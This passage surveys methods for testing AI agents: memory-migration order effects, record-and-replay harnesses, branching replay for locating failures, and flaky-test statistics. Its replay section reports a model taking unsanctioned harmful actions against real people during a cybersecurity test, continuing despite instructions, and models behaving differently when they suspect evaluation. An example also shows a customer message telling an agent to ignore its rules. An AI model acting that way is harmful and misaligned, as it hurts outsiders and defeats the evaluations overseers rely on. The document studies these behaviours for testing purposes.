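The main result comes from five pairs of small memory systems, all trained to choose the action with the highest total score. One system in each pair adds up each action's scores. The other is a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal state after every record. Within each pair, the two systems made identical choices from the original histories and from an empty memory, so an ordinary test would show no difference between them. When the researchers moved intact records to new positions, the adding system changed none of its decisions, because a sum is the same in any order. The recurrent network changed between 54% and 80% of its decisions, depending on the pair. Nothing in its training had stopped it from relying on how the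 records were arranged.

The only way to learn how a memory system responds to a rearranged history is to test it with one. Adding more tests of the ordinary kind would not help, because for any memory system and any finite set of test questions, someone could write a lookup table that gives the same answers and ignores every change to the log.

With GPT-6 Astra, the researchers put a full log of 24 records in the prompt. Reassigning scores changed about 81% of its decisions, while moving intact records or renaming actions consistently changed none. It always chose the action with the highest average score. But when the researchers swapped the action names in the log and left the menu unchanged, every decision changed, because each score now belonged to a different action. A migration that updates identifiers in the memory but not in the agent's tools could cause the same error.

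Order mattered again once storage was limited. Four systems, each with room for 16 records, had nearly identical ordinary scores (0.674 to 0.677), but reordering the log changed the retrieved text in only one of them. That system discards whichever record arrived first when it runs out of room. Its retrieved text changed in all 64 test cases, and its order effect on decisions was about 52 points. Restoring it from a backup that lists records in another order would therefore give the agent a different memory.

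Reordering did little harm in that experiment, lowering the system's score on new tasks from 0.673 to 0.668. An agent with no memory scored 0.669, so memory had added only 0.004 and these tasks could hardly have shown serious harm from reordering it.

Attaching scores to the wrong actions did much more harm. In another experiment, an agent received records of eight past trials of machine-learning designs, ran three new trials and submitted a final design. Reassigning the old scores to the wrong designs cut its final result from 0.618 to 0.359, although its three new measurements were correct. With the same faulty log, a simple program that tried three designs at random and submitted the one with the highest recorded score got 0.443. On 24 debugging tasks, reassigning scores lowered the share of hidden tests passed from 100% to 87.5%, while moving intact records left every final submission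 unchanged.

### Why other order tests found smaller effects

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested the effect of order, using their trigger-probe protocol with the same probes and the same amount of history. They shuffled the history in blocks of 50 interactions, then one interaction at a time. In both cases, memory-induced violations generally still rose as the memory grew. However, shuffling single interactions greatly reduced the rate for MemTree, which organises its records as a tree. The researchers concluded that accumulated content was the main cause, and that order mattered less and to a degree that depends on the design.

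In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that remembers earlier tasks and predicts an agent's next step, or the environment's response, so that the system can start work early. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the model with full memory was 40.0% accurate in the original task order, 42.4% after shuffling and 38.0% with similar tasks grouped together. Without memory, it was about 16% accurate in every order. The researchers suggest that accuracy was lower with grouping because the memory held less varied examples early on. Memory helped in every order on all six benchmarks, but the best memory design sometimes changed with the order. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, the full design performed best in the original order, while a simpler one that only retrieves past episodes performed best with grouped tasks. A company that compared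 designs in a single order could have chosen the wrong one, though the gaps were only a few points and may be partly due to chance.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Prologue*, studied agents that rewrite their memory after each task. They built memories from the same programming problems in five shuffled orders, froze them, and tested each on the same new problems. Accuracy varied noticeably with the order. It was higher and varied less with Janus, a program that checks suspicious updates by testing the old and new memories on a small set of tasks and keeping the better one. In one case, Janus rejected an update that would have lowered accuracy on those tasks from 58.3% to 25.0%. Since each order produced only one result and the model sampled at temperature 0.7, randomness probably explains some of the variation.

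These findings differ partly because the memories discard different amounts. The compactor in *RoutePrism* reduced four to seven records to fewer than two on average, so changing which records survived could remove the only evidence. Several of the designs that Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested keep far more, and their histories contain many similar cases. If one record that could cause a violation is missing or hard to find, another can probably take its place. Systems that rewrite their memory fall between these two cases, because each version builds on the last and an early detail can disappear for good.

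*RoutePrism* and *ReplayLens* count changes question by question, whereas the other three studies report averages. If an agent commits violations on 12 of 40 probes, its violation rate is 0.3, and the rate would still be 0.3 if shuffling led to violations on 12 different probes. So Al-Tawaha and colleagues may well be right that order has little effect on the overall trend, but that is weak evidence that a particular customer's case will have the same outcome after a migration.

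### Approving a memory migration

For the refund agent, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. Save a snapshot of the old memory, and write down what the migration should change (the order, the identifiers, the wording or the choice of records).
2. Match the old and new records one by one. Each should appear once, with the same customer, date, outcome and rating. This needs no model runs, and it catches misattached scores, the most harmful fault in the experiments above. If the migration writes summaries, link each one to its source records.
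3. Build the new memory again with the records in reverse order but with their dates unchanged. If the two builds differ, sort the records by a fixed key, such as the time of the original case, and rebuild. If order still matters, record the import order as part of the tested set-up.
4. Choose about 25 probes. Janus uses 12 tasks that represent the whole history, eight whose results changed with earlier versions of the memory, and five recent ones. Removing the recent tasks hurt its performance most.
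5. Take every memory search from saved runs of these probes and send it to both memories. If the returned text is identical, the earlier results for that probe should still hold, provided that the rest of the set-up is the same and the agent makes no new searches. Matching only the first prompt isn't enough for an agent that searches again later.
6. For the other probes, run the agent ten times from fresh copies of each memory, which takes at most 500 runs. Compare the pass rates, and calculate how far the decisions differ beyond ordinary disagreement.
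7. Where results have worsened, put back any missing record and, in separate runs, insert an irrelevant one of the same length. If only the missing record helps, change the migration so that it keeps such records.
8. Approve the new memory if it stays within limits set before the test, such as no refunds to unverified accounts and no more than a stated fall in the pass rate. Some decisions may be supposed to change. If the migration removed an outdated refund limit, the tester should check that the agent has stopped applying it.

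## Replaying recorded runs

A tester who checks a new memory by sending it the searches from old runs uses only a small part of what those runs contain. With a complete recording, the tester can replay the agent's run without calling the model, either in full or up to a chosen step, from which the agent continues live.

### Record and replay in debugging

Most of what a program does follows from its code and starting data, so running it again reproduces it. The rest depends on outside factors, such as the time, random numbers, replies from other computers and the order in which parallel parts of the program run. A record-and-replay debugger records these during a run and reproduces them at the same points when the program runs again. The program then makes the same mistake every time, so an engineer can pause it just before the mistake and inspect its state. *Good to Go* (2026) mentions rr,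 a debugger of this kind, and a related practice in web testing, where programmers save a server's replies in files called cassettes.

In an agent, the scaffold is the part that a computer can work out again, and the responses of the model and tools are the outside values. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for a faithful replay:

- The task, starting state, code and settings are the same.
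- The scaffold always does the same thing when given the same state and inputs.
- The recording includes every response, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the agent's state.
- The replay program checks the position and content of each request before returning a saved response.

The model doesn't have to be deterministic, because the replay never calls it, so the method works with hosted models too.

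*Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a different technique, which records successful runs and turns them into guidance for similar new tasks. This makes an agent cheaper to run and more predictable, but it doesn't test the agent.

### Building a replay harness

A replay harness is the program that records the responses and later returns them. It can intercept calls inside the agent's code or on the network. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a harness that works inside the code. The developer adds a one-line label to each function that calls the model, calls a tool or makes a routing decision, and the harness saves the function's inputs and outputs. An unlabelled call runs live during replay without any warning. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, a tool that works on the network by placing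 a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agent and every outside service. The proxy can catch calls that a developer forgot to label, but clock readings and draws from a local random number generator have to be handled separately because they never cross the network.

Mudasiru replayed recordings 250 times across five workloads with perfect fidelity, and the median time per step fell by 98.3%. The number of workloads is more informative than the number of replays, because a recording that replays correctly once should keep doing so.

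#### What to store

Chronicle records each call's input, output, model version and sampling settings. Recording adds a median of 23 microseconds per call, while calls to a small model on a laptop took about three seconds. The record also needs to include errors, because many failures begin with one. Chronicle can't yet reproduce a saved error during replay, so its replay would misrepresent a run that went wrong after a tool timed out. It also doesn't capture tool calls that run in parallel.

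#### Matching requests to responses

The harness must match each new request to a saved response. Chronicle does this by call order, so the third call to a function gets the third saved response from that function. If the number of calls changes, the replay stops. But if new code looks up the same two orders in reverse, the number of calls stays the same and each lookup returns the other order's details. Chawla and Koul acknowledge this gap and suggest checking the sequence of calls, but the released version doesn't do so.

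*The Log is the Agent* (2026) instead computes a fingerprint of the whole request, including the system message, the user's messages, the model's name and the tool definitions. Changing one word of the prompt changes the fingerprint, so the harness can't return a response recorded for a different prompt. But identical requests can get different responses. An agent that checks a parcel twice may first read "in transit" and then "delivered", and a store with one response per fingerprint would return the same status both times. Checking both the request's position in the run and its content, as *Repair or Resample?* requires, solves both problems.

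Exact matching also fails when requests differ in ways that don't matter, such as a new request number. agrepl therefore sorts differences in web headers into signal and noise. But ignoring too much is risky. If the harness ignores every date, it may answer a request dated day 31 with a refund decision made on day 29.

#### Requests with no match

When a request matches nothing in the record, a harness could call the live model and continue. This is convenient, but it can ruin the test. The run then mixes saved and new responses, so its result may change between replays, and the developer can't tell whether the code or a new sample caused the change. The later saved responses may also no longer fit, because they were recorded in a conversation that went differently. If the unmatched request is a tool call, running it live may repeat a real action, such as refunding a customer twice.

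When a request doesn't match any saved one, the safest default is to stop the replay and show the request next to the nearest saved one. *The Log is the Agent* has a strict mode that does much the same. A function that reads the clock passes a permissive replay but fails a strict one, with an error that identifies the event responsible. agrepl blocks all outgoing network traffic during replay, so an unmatched request can't reach a live service. If a tester wants the agent to continue after a mismatch, the rule for doing so belongs in the test plan, as it does with Khatchadourian's frozen tools.

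Developers also need to check which calls a replay mode covers. The default mode in *NovaFabric* (2026) reuses every recorded model response but still sends tool calls to the live environment. A refund agent replayed this way would need a substitute payment service.

### Secrets and personal data

Recordings are useful because they are complete, but this also makes them sensitive. They can contain customers' names and addresses, the company's instructions to the agent, and passwords or access keys. Testing with an invented customer keeps real names and addresses out of the recording, but the failures most worth recording often involve real customers.

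agrepl's *Why Local-First?* describes keeping recordings in files on the developer's own computer instead of sending them to an outside service. This helps until someone adds a recording to the project's shared code so that the test can run automatically. Everyone with access to the code can then read it, and deleting the file later may leave a copy in the project's history. Chronicle removes sensitive values before it writes anything to disk.

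Redaction can break a replay. If the stored request has a placeholder where the new request has a name, their fingerprints differ, so the harness has to redact new requests the same way before it compares fingerprints. Placeholders also have to preserve the differences the test depends on. One of Chronicle's incidents involves a payout to a substituted bank account, and the fix checks the account. If redaction replaced both account numbers with the same word, a check that compares them would find a match and approve the payment. Giving each account its own consistent placeholder avoids this.

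Some investigations need the original text. After a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a few researchers there and at Anthropic worked from complete transcripts, and a larger group saw redacted copies.

### Three kinds of replay

| Kind | Taken from the record | Run live | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | every model and tool response | only the code between them | Does the surrounding code still handle this run in the same way? |
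| Cut-point replay | chosen steps, usually those before a change | the changed code and what follows | Does the change prevent this failure? |
| Branching replay | the history up to one step | the model and tools from that step on, many times | How often does the agent fail from here? |

Full replay works well for testing repairs to the scaffold. For example, a developer could correct the parser that caused the unmarked default decisions in Khatchadourian's old logs, then rerun it on the saved text without paying for model calls. But full replay can't test a repair to a tool, because it never runs the tool's code.

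#### A trade order in Chronicle

One of Chronicle's six incidents shows how cut-point replay gets around this. A user asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares. The trading tool treated that figure as the number of shares and sold 1,000, for about $190,000. The recording contains three calls: a model call that orders the sale, a tool call that executes it, and a model call that responds to the result.

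A developer repairs the tool by adding a limit on the value of an order. To test the repair, the harness takes the first model call from the record, so the tool receives the same arguments that caused the trouble. The tool and the second model call run live. The original tool sells the shares again and fails the test, while the repaired tool refuses the order and passes. Versions of the repaired tool with harmless wording changes also pass. If the harness took all three calls from the record, the tool would always appear to have sold 1,000 shares, and the test would fail with or without the repair.

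Cut-point tests gave the right verdict in all six incidents, which also included a refund that took its amount from the order number and an email sent to too many people. Full replay reproduced every run identically in 20 repetitions. In both experiments, fixed code simulated Chronicle's model calls, so the results show that the harness saves and returns responses correctly, but not how well it works with a real model. Chawla and Koul also wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together, and each run has only three steps.

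They then tested whether the checks could catch mistakes in the repairs. A program made 192 altered versions of the repaired tools, each with one small change, such as a different comparison or number. The cut-point tests detected 51 of them. Tests that took every step from the record detected none, because the altered code never ran.

Of the 141 undetected changes, 110 made no difference to how the tool handled the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have found them. The other 31 altered details that the check ignores, such as a status label, and the tool still blocked the harmful action. Some of the 110 could still matter for other inputs. Suppose the repair limits orders to $10,000 and a typing error raises the limit to $100,000. The tool still refuses the recorded $190,000 order, so the test passes, but the tool would now accept a mistaken order for $90,000. A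 team can catch this error by adding ordinary tests just above and below the limit.

### What a recording leaves out

A collection of runs that were saved because something went wrong does not represent the agent's work as a whole. If a new version passes all 50 replays in such a collection, it has fixed those 50 failures, but its overall pass rate is still unknown. Estimating that rate requires live runs on tasks that were not chosen because the agent had failed on them.

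Replay also can't show what a model would have written in reply to a request it never received. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) therefore accepts a replayed comparison between two policies only when the recording covers everything the alternative depends on, which excludes any change that needs a new model response. In the trade example, a real model that learns of the refusal might correct the order to about five shares, or it might split the sale into smaller orders that each stay under the limit. A developer can't tell from the recording which is more likely.

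The same limit rules out full replay for most tests of memory. Changing the memory usually changes the text in the prompt, but the saved responses were generated from the old prompt. A harness that checks each prompt against the recording will stop at the first model call that includes the new text, while one that doesn't check will return the old response and make the new memory look harmless.

Replaying a tool's saved response doesn't repeat the changes the tool made elsewhere. If the harness returns "refund issued" from the record, no refund enters the database. If a later step runs live and checks the database, it will find no refund, and the agent may try to issue the refund again. Testers can avoid this by starting the live part from a snapshot that matches the recorded history. A tool may also read something that the harness didn't save, such as the current exchange rate. *Proof of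 Execution* (2026) distinguishes between calculations that a computer can repeat, data that the harness can copy in advance, and changing inputs that nobody captured. It treats the last group as impossible to replay. Even a perfect replay reflects conditions at the time of the recording, and the refund policy may have changed since.

### Branching replay

Branching replay estimates how often an agent fails from a given step in a recorded run, instead of reproducing the run exactly. The tester restores the agent's history and environment at that step, samples the model's next action again, and runs the agent to the end. Repeating this many times gives the estimated failure rate.

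*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this method to find the step responsible for a failure. In the main example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the payment tool and writes a confirmation. The payment call causes the harm, but the agent has already decided on the refund by then.

Redrawing one step also redraws everything after it, which makes the results easy to misread. Suppose that after reading the message, the agent decides to pay 60% of the time and always carries out its decision. If the tester redraws the lookup, the agent has to decide again, and 60% of the runs end in a wrong refund. Redrawing the decision also gives 60%, while redrawing the payment call gives 100%. The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision, although it had no influence on the outcome. Shah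 therefore picks the latest step at which a redraw still makes a clear difference to the result, in this case the decision.

Whether a difference is clear depends on the number of runs. If redrawing the payment call rescued 5% of runs, there would be a 60% chance that ten attempts all failed. In that case, the tester would place the agent's commitment one step too early.

Some failures need two mistakes. Shah tested this case with an artificial process in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The published total implies that each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The probability of a bad outcome is then:

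- 1 if both steps stay as they were in the failed run;
- 0.3 if one stays and the other is redrawn;
- 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if both are redrawn.

Together the two original mistakes raise the probability from 0.09 to 1, a difference of 0.91. Redrawing one step at a time attributes 0.91 to the first step and 0.70 to the second, because redrawing the first also redraws the second. The total, 1.61, is too large. Shah instead uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each step adds over every order in which the steps could be held fixed. Holding a step fixed first adds 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, and holding it fixed second adds 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. Each step therefore averages 0.455, and the two add up to 0.91. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 from random samples.

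The artificial process has a known answer, so it is a good test of the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the method works on long runs with real tools. Shah's demonstrations use mocked tools, and the method doesn't cover tools with lasting effects.

#### Branching with a real coding agent

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied the same idea to a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. They ran it eight times on each of 150 tasks and studied failed runs from the 21 tasks that it solved two to six times. A task that the agent never solves has no step at which success was lost. To restore a given step, they repeated the recorded commands in a fresh container and, after each command, compared the output and changed files with the record. The agent then continued with a new seed and the rest of its 100-step limit.

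Shen and colleagues tried to rebuild 94 runs, but only 70 passed this comparison, even though the program ignored known harmless differences such as timestamps and temporary file names. The other runs printed values that changed each time. The researchers dropped them, so the results apply to work whose commands give repeatable output. The final set had 47 failed runs and 15,576 continuations, an average of 331 per run.

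Asking another model to read the transcript and point to the first mistake takes less computation, but the study suggests that this is a poor substitute. Four judge models named 95 different steps that were then tested, and 64 of these showed no measured drop in the agent's chance of success. Some of those estimates came from only 16 continuations before the step and 16 after it, so they could easily have missed a real drop of 0.1. But restarting the agent at the judges' chosen steps also lowered its expected success rate, while restarting at the point suggested by the measurements raised it from 0.44 to 0.57.

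When the recorded run is a conversation, the user's replies also have to be generated live. *SecondChance* (2026), which tests whether agents can recover from an error, has a simulated user respond to each new continuation. It also checks the restored files and data before the model acts.

### Replaying a scenario to estimate rates

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real outsiders during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. AISI investigated why the model had acted this way and whether it and other models would do so again, and published its findings that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026).

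The technical account is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the history of the most serious run up to just before a key action, condensed it into a summary, as many agents do in long runs, and restarted the model from that summary. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications, all suggesting or stating that the person affected was real and had nothing to do with the test. A simulator with no internet access produced the tool responses. The researchers ran each of ten models 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 times per model.

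This is a branching replay in which the tester also changes one part of the context, so it can show whether that information affects the agent's behaviour. The information had no visible effect on Mythos 5, which continued the harmful action in every run even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%.

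The researchers also gave the models the same summaries and asked them direct questions. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task. Most other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although for some the gap nearly disappeared when they were asked only whether the person was real. Similarly, a refund agent may tell its operator that it would not pay an unverified customer and still pay one.

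These percentages apply only to an agent that has already reached the point where the replay begins, which the model reached in one particular run after a long series of failed attempts. They do not estimate how often the original incident would recur. The starting text also differed from the original in every condition, because the researchers corrected the model's own summary, which had misleadingly described real people as simulated.

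To see how widespread the behaviour was, they built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran each two to five times per model. Mythos 5 took the most serious kind of action in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Every scenario began with failed attempts at a cybersecurity task, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in other kinds of work.

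#### When the model suspects a test

Some of the fall from 60% to almost nothing may be a real improvement. But the newer Anthropic models also wrote much more often in their reasoning that someone might be testing their conduct, though Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently with customers, in which case the measured rate is too low. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate this explanation from a real improvement.

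Suspicion can also raise the rate, because a model that believes its tools are simulated may take actions it would avoid if it thought real people could suffer. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replayed incident. They argue that harmful behaviour should still count as important evidence in such cases, because Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated during the incident. That is a good reason to investigate every such failure, but the 32% measured for GPT-6 Astra is still not a forecast for real use.

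Testers can vary the realism of the simulation while keeping the task the same. If the failure rate changes as the simulated tools become more convincing, the rate depends partly on the simulation. This is better than discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the remaining runs may differ in other ways, for instance because the model gave up before it reached anything suspicious. For an agent that handles refunds, much of the realism can come from recordings, since real order records and customer messages, suitably redacted, are harder to recognise as a test than invented ones.

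## What research on flaky tests says about reruns

Ordinary software tests also change their results from run to run, and engineers were studying the problem years before anyone tested agents. It matters most in regression testing, where a team reruns its tests after every change to the code. If a test passed yesterday and fails today, developers suspect the latest change, but a flaky test can send them looking for a fault that isn't there. According to Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, Google's testing system recorded about 1.6 million test failures a day, of which 73,000 came from flaky tests. SAP spends 500 hours of computing time a day on restarts after flaky failures in the main code of its HANA database, as Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2024) report in *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?*

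Engineers' methods for measuring flakiness work well for agents, but some of their ways of coping with flaky tests would make an agent look far better than it is.

### Why tests become flaky

Luo and colleagues examined 201 code changes that probably fixed flaky tests in Apache Software Foundation projects, and identified the cause in 161 cases. The most common cause was a test not waiting properly for a slow operation (74 cases), followed by parts of a program interfering with each other while running at the same time (32) and tests depending on the order in which they ran (19).

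Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, found a very different mix of causes. They ran the tests of 22,352 projects 400 times, half in a fixed order and half in random orders, and 7,571 of the 876,186 tests were flaky. Test order accounted for 59% of the flaky tests, and faults in the testing infrastructure, such as a failed installation, accounted for 28%. Of 100 tests sampled from the remaining 13%, 42 involved the network and 37 involved randomness.

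The two studies differ in both programming language and method. Luo and colleagues studied tests that developers had noticed and repaired, while Gruber and colleagues deliberately shuffled the tests, which exposes problems nobody has noticed yet. The same causes can affect agents, but neither set of shares is a forecast for them. The software examples below come from these two studies.

| Cause | In a software test | In an agent test |
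|---|---|---|
| Timing | The test gives a server two seconds to respond | A tool call times out on a busy machine |
| Shared state | Two parts of a program change the same table at once | Two agents edit the same file |
| Network | An address lookup gets no reply within ten seconds | The payment service drops a request |
| Randomness | The test shuffles a pack of cards and expects a new card on top | The model samples different tokens |
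| Test order | The test reads a file that another test has to write first | The agent reads notes left by an earlier task |

### When one test makes the next fail

In *Empirically revisiting the test independence assumption*, Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2014) state the ideal that no test should affect another's result. A single leftover record can break this independence. Suppose test A adds order 1001 to a database, checks that the order is there, and finishes without deleting it. Test B checks that a new shop has no orders. Both pass if B runs first. If A runs first, B finds order 1001 and fails, although the shop's code is correct.

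Engineers call A the polluter and B the victim. The opposite problem is a test that passes only because an earlier test has set up the state it needs. For example, a test that refunds order 1001 would pass after A and fail on its own.

An agent whose memory or files survive between tasks can have both problems. In one task, it might grant a late refund as an exception and save a note about it. In the next, it reads the note and refunds a customer who doesn't qualify. If the tasks were reversed, it might pass both. It could also pass a difficult task only because an earlier one left the answer in its files, in which case the result overstates what it can do from a clean start.

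Repeating the tests in their usual order can't reveal a dependence on order. Lam, Oei and colleagues (2019), in *iDFlakies*, therefore reordered the tests of 683 Java projects, and classified 50.5% of the 422 flaky tests they found as order-dependent. In test suites that contained flaky tests, a run in the original order had a 2.7% chance of a flaky failure. Reversing the order raised the chance to 50%. When a test failed in a new order, their program repeated that order up to the failing test. A second failure suggested that order was to blame, while a pass pointed to some other cause. (Chance can also produce two failures in a row, and later checks overturned 29 of the program's early classifications.)

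Leftover data can also build up slowly. *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns* (Lam, Winter and colleagues, 2020) describes three tests that shared a pool of 152 network ports. Each test marked the port it used by creating a file that nothing ever deleted. After 50 rounds, the tests had marked 150 ports. Two of them passed in round 51 and one failed, and from round 52 all three failed every time. Each batch of 100 rounds started on a fresh machine, so the measured failure rates were 49%, 49% and 50%. The failures were not random, even though these rates resemble those of a coin toss. An agent whose memory fills up after 50 tasks could produce the same average, which would not describe its behaviour before or after that point. Plotting the results in the order of the runs would show the change.

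In the study by Luo and colleagues, developers fixed 14 of the 19 order-dependent tests by setting up or cleaning the shared state. Restoring a snapshot does this for an agent, but an agent that will keep its memory once deployed also needs to be tested with the fixed probes at several memory ages.

Order can also change how often a test fails without deciding the result. In the 2020 study by Lam and colleagues, 70 of 98 flaky tests had significantly different failure rates in different orders. One test with a time limit of 1.5 seconds failed 39.1% of the time when run alone and 10.9% of the time with the rest of its suite, because earlier tests had often led Java to speed up the code it needed. Agents already vary from run to run, so order is more likely to change how often they fail than to decide whether they fail. A single reversed run can catch large problems with little effort, but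 finding smaller ones requires comparing pass rates across several orders. For a fixed number of runs, Lam and colleagues recommend trying more orders with fewer runs of each.

### How many reruns it takes to see a failure

Suppose a test fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. One run passes with probability 1 − p, so n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

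1 − (1 − p)^n

To make this chance at least 95%, (1 − p)^n must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01, the right-hand side is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so the tester needs 299 runs. For small p, 3/p gives nearly the same answer.

| Failure rate per run | Chance of a failure in 10 runs | In 100 runs | In 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
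|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

Using a version of this formula, Gruber and colleagues calculated that a typical flaky Python test that doesn't depend on test order needs 170 runs for a 95% chance of detecting its flakiness. By the formula above, that corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.7%. Order-dependent tests typically need 31 runs in random orders. After a failure, a single rerun is usually enough to get a pass, because most of these tests pass nearly every time.

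Some failures are far rarer. Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, studied Qiskit Terra, a library for programming quantum computers whose tests run on ordinary computers. They ran the tests 10,000 times on each of 23 releases, using about 70 years of processor time. Only 62 of 27,026 tests were flaky. Their median failure rate was 9 in 10,000, so a test at the median would need about 3,300 runs for a 95% chance of failing at least once. Three of the flaky tests failed in at least 99% of runs, and 52 were flaky in more than one release.

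Kim and colleagues suggest a few reruns after each code change, more overnight, and the largest number before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness. They note that a release with no failures in 10,000 runs may still contain flaky tests. Their runs used a fixed test order in a controlled environment, so more repetitions would not reveal a fault that appears only with a different order or on a slower machine.

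Most agents discussed so far fail often enough that ten or twenty runs will expose the problem. The figures for rare failures matter for actions that an operator can almost never tolerate. If a refund agent pays an unverified account once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who runs the case 100 times has about a 90% chance of missing it.

### From a yes-or-no label to a failure rate

Since a test may need thousands of runs to show that it is flaky, the label depends partly on how patient the tester is. Berndt and colleagues instead calculate a flakiness rate over a given period:

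flakiness rate = number of flaky failures / number of runs

A study of over 1.5 million runs of SAP HANA's tests counted a failure as flaky if the same test also passed on the same version of the code. It found that slower tests had flaky failures more often. Across groups of tests sorted by running time, the correlation between average duration and flakiness rate was 0.74, and 0.79 in a separate experiment. These correlations compare only 12 group averages, so they are much weaker evidence about any single test. One possible explanation is that an outage is more likely to occur during a longer run. If an interruption has a 1% chance of striking in any ten minutes, it will strike about 6% of hour-long runs, whether they are tests or agent tasks.

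A plain failure rate still mixes two kinds of trouble. Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) separates them with a score that the company, now called Meta, has used since 2018. The model behind it gives each test two numbers:

- b is the probability that the code or the surroundings are in a bad state, in which the test always fails.
- f is the probability that the test fails even though the state is good. This is the flakiness score.

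If the system retries a failed test once and the state doesn't change in between, the possible results have these probabilities:

- pass at once: (1 − b) × (1 − f)
- fail, then pass: (1 − b) × f × (1 − f)
- fail twice: b + (1 − b) × f²

Suppose two tests each fail 100 of 1,000 first attempts. One test's failures are all random (b = 0, f = 0.1), so about 90 of its 100 retries pass. The other's all come from a bad state (b = 0.1, f = 0), so every retry fails. Facebook estimates b and f from a test's recent results and measures the uncertainty of those estimates. When a wrong setting breaks a reliable test for a day, the test's flakiness score stays near zero despite the many failures.

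The same separation is useful for agents. A broken payment service is a bad state, while an agent that sometimes misreads the refund policy fails in a good one. But the score serves a different purpose for agents. Facebook's engineers trust a pass and treat a failure as "merely a hint to run the test again". They call any failure flaky if the test could have passed on the same code in the same surroundings. That definition would cover nearly every mistake an agent makes at random, including a wrong refund. An agent's operator wants to know the failure rate f, and has no more reason to trust a pass than a failure.

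### What retries do to a pass rate

Many teams rerun a failed test and accept it if any attempt passes. With a true pass rate of 0.8 and up to three attempts, the reported pass rate is

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

Counting a test as passed if any of three attempts succeeds is the same as reporting pass@3. Retries also hide deterioration. If the pass rate for a single attempt drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the reported rate drops only from 0.992 to 0.936, so a loss of 20 percentage points looks like one of less than 6.

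Luo and colleagues report that Google reran a failing test up to ten times and labelled it flaky if any rerun passed. If a team counted such reruns as passes, an agent that succeeds on only 30% of attempts would pass 98% of its tests. Retrying is reasonable when the program under test is deterministic and the developer wants to know whether a failure was a false alarm. An agent's failed attempt, however, is usually a genuine result, so it should count unless a fault outside the agent interrupted the run.

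### Why back-to-back reruns can mislead

The rerun formula assumes that each run's result is independent of the others. If a fault in the test servers appears on 1% of days and makes every run fail on those days, a tester who does 299 runs in one afternoon has a 1% chance of seeing it, although the formula gives 95%. Spreading the runs over 299 separate days would give a 95% chance, if the faulty days are independent. Kim and colleagues warn that clustered failures can make their own estimates of the necessary runs too low.

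Failures often cluster. In a 2020 study, Lam and colleagues ran each test suite 4,000 times and recorded the longest streak of failures for each of 107 flaky tests. The streak was five or fewer for 87.8% of the tests, so the researchers consider up to five reruns enough to check most failures. But ten tests failed at least 49 times in a row, so even Google's ten reruns could have failed to show that those tests can pass.

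Gruber and colleagues used clustering to find infrastructure faults. They divided 200 runs into ten blocks of 20, running each block without a break on one machine and separating the blocks by hours and across different machines. If a test's results changed only between blocks, they attributed the changes to infrastructure. If the results changed within a block, they looked for the cause in the project. A tester can use the same arrangement for an agent, but an agent that fails a task 1% of the time may fail only once, in one block, so the pattern is convincing only when whole blocks fail.

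Another simple check is the flip rate, the share of consecutive pairs of results that differ. *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (Gruber, Heine and colleagues, 2023) uses it to predict which tests are flaky. Ten passes followed by ten failures give one change in 19 pairs, a flip rate of 5%. If the runs were independent, the expected flip rate would be 2 × pass rate × failure rate, or about 50% in this example. A rate far below the expected one suggests that something changed during the test.

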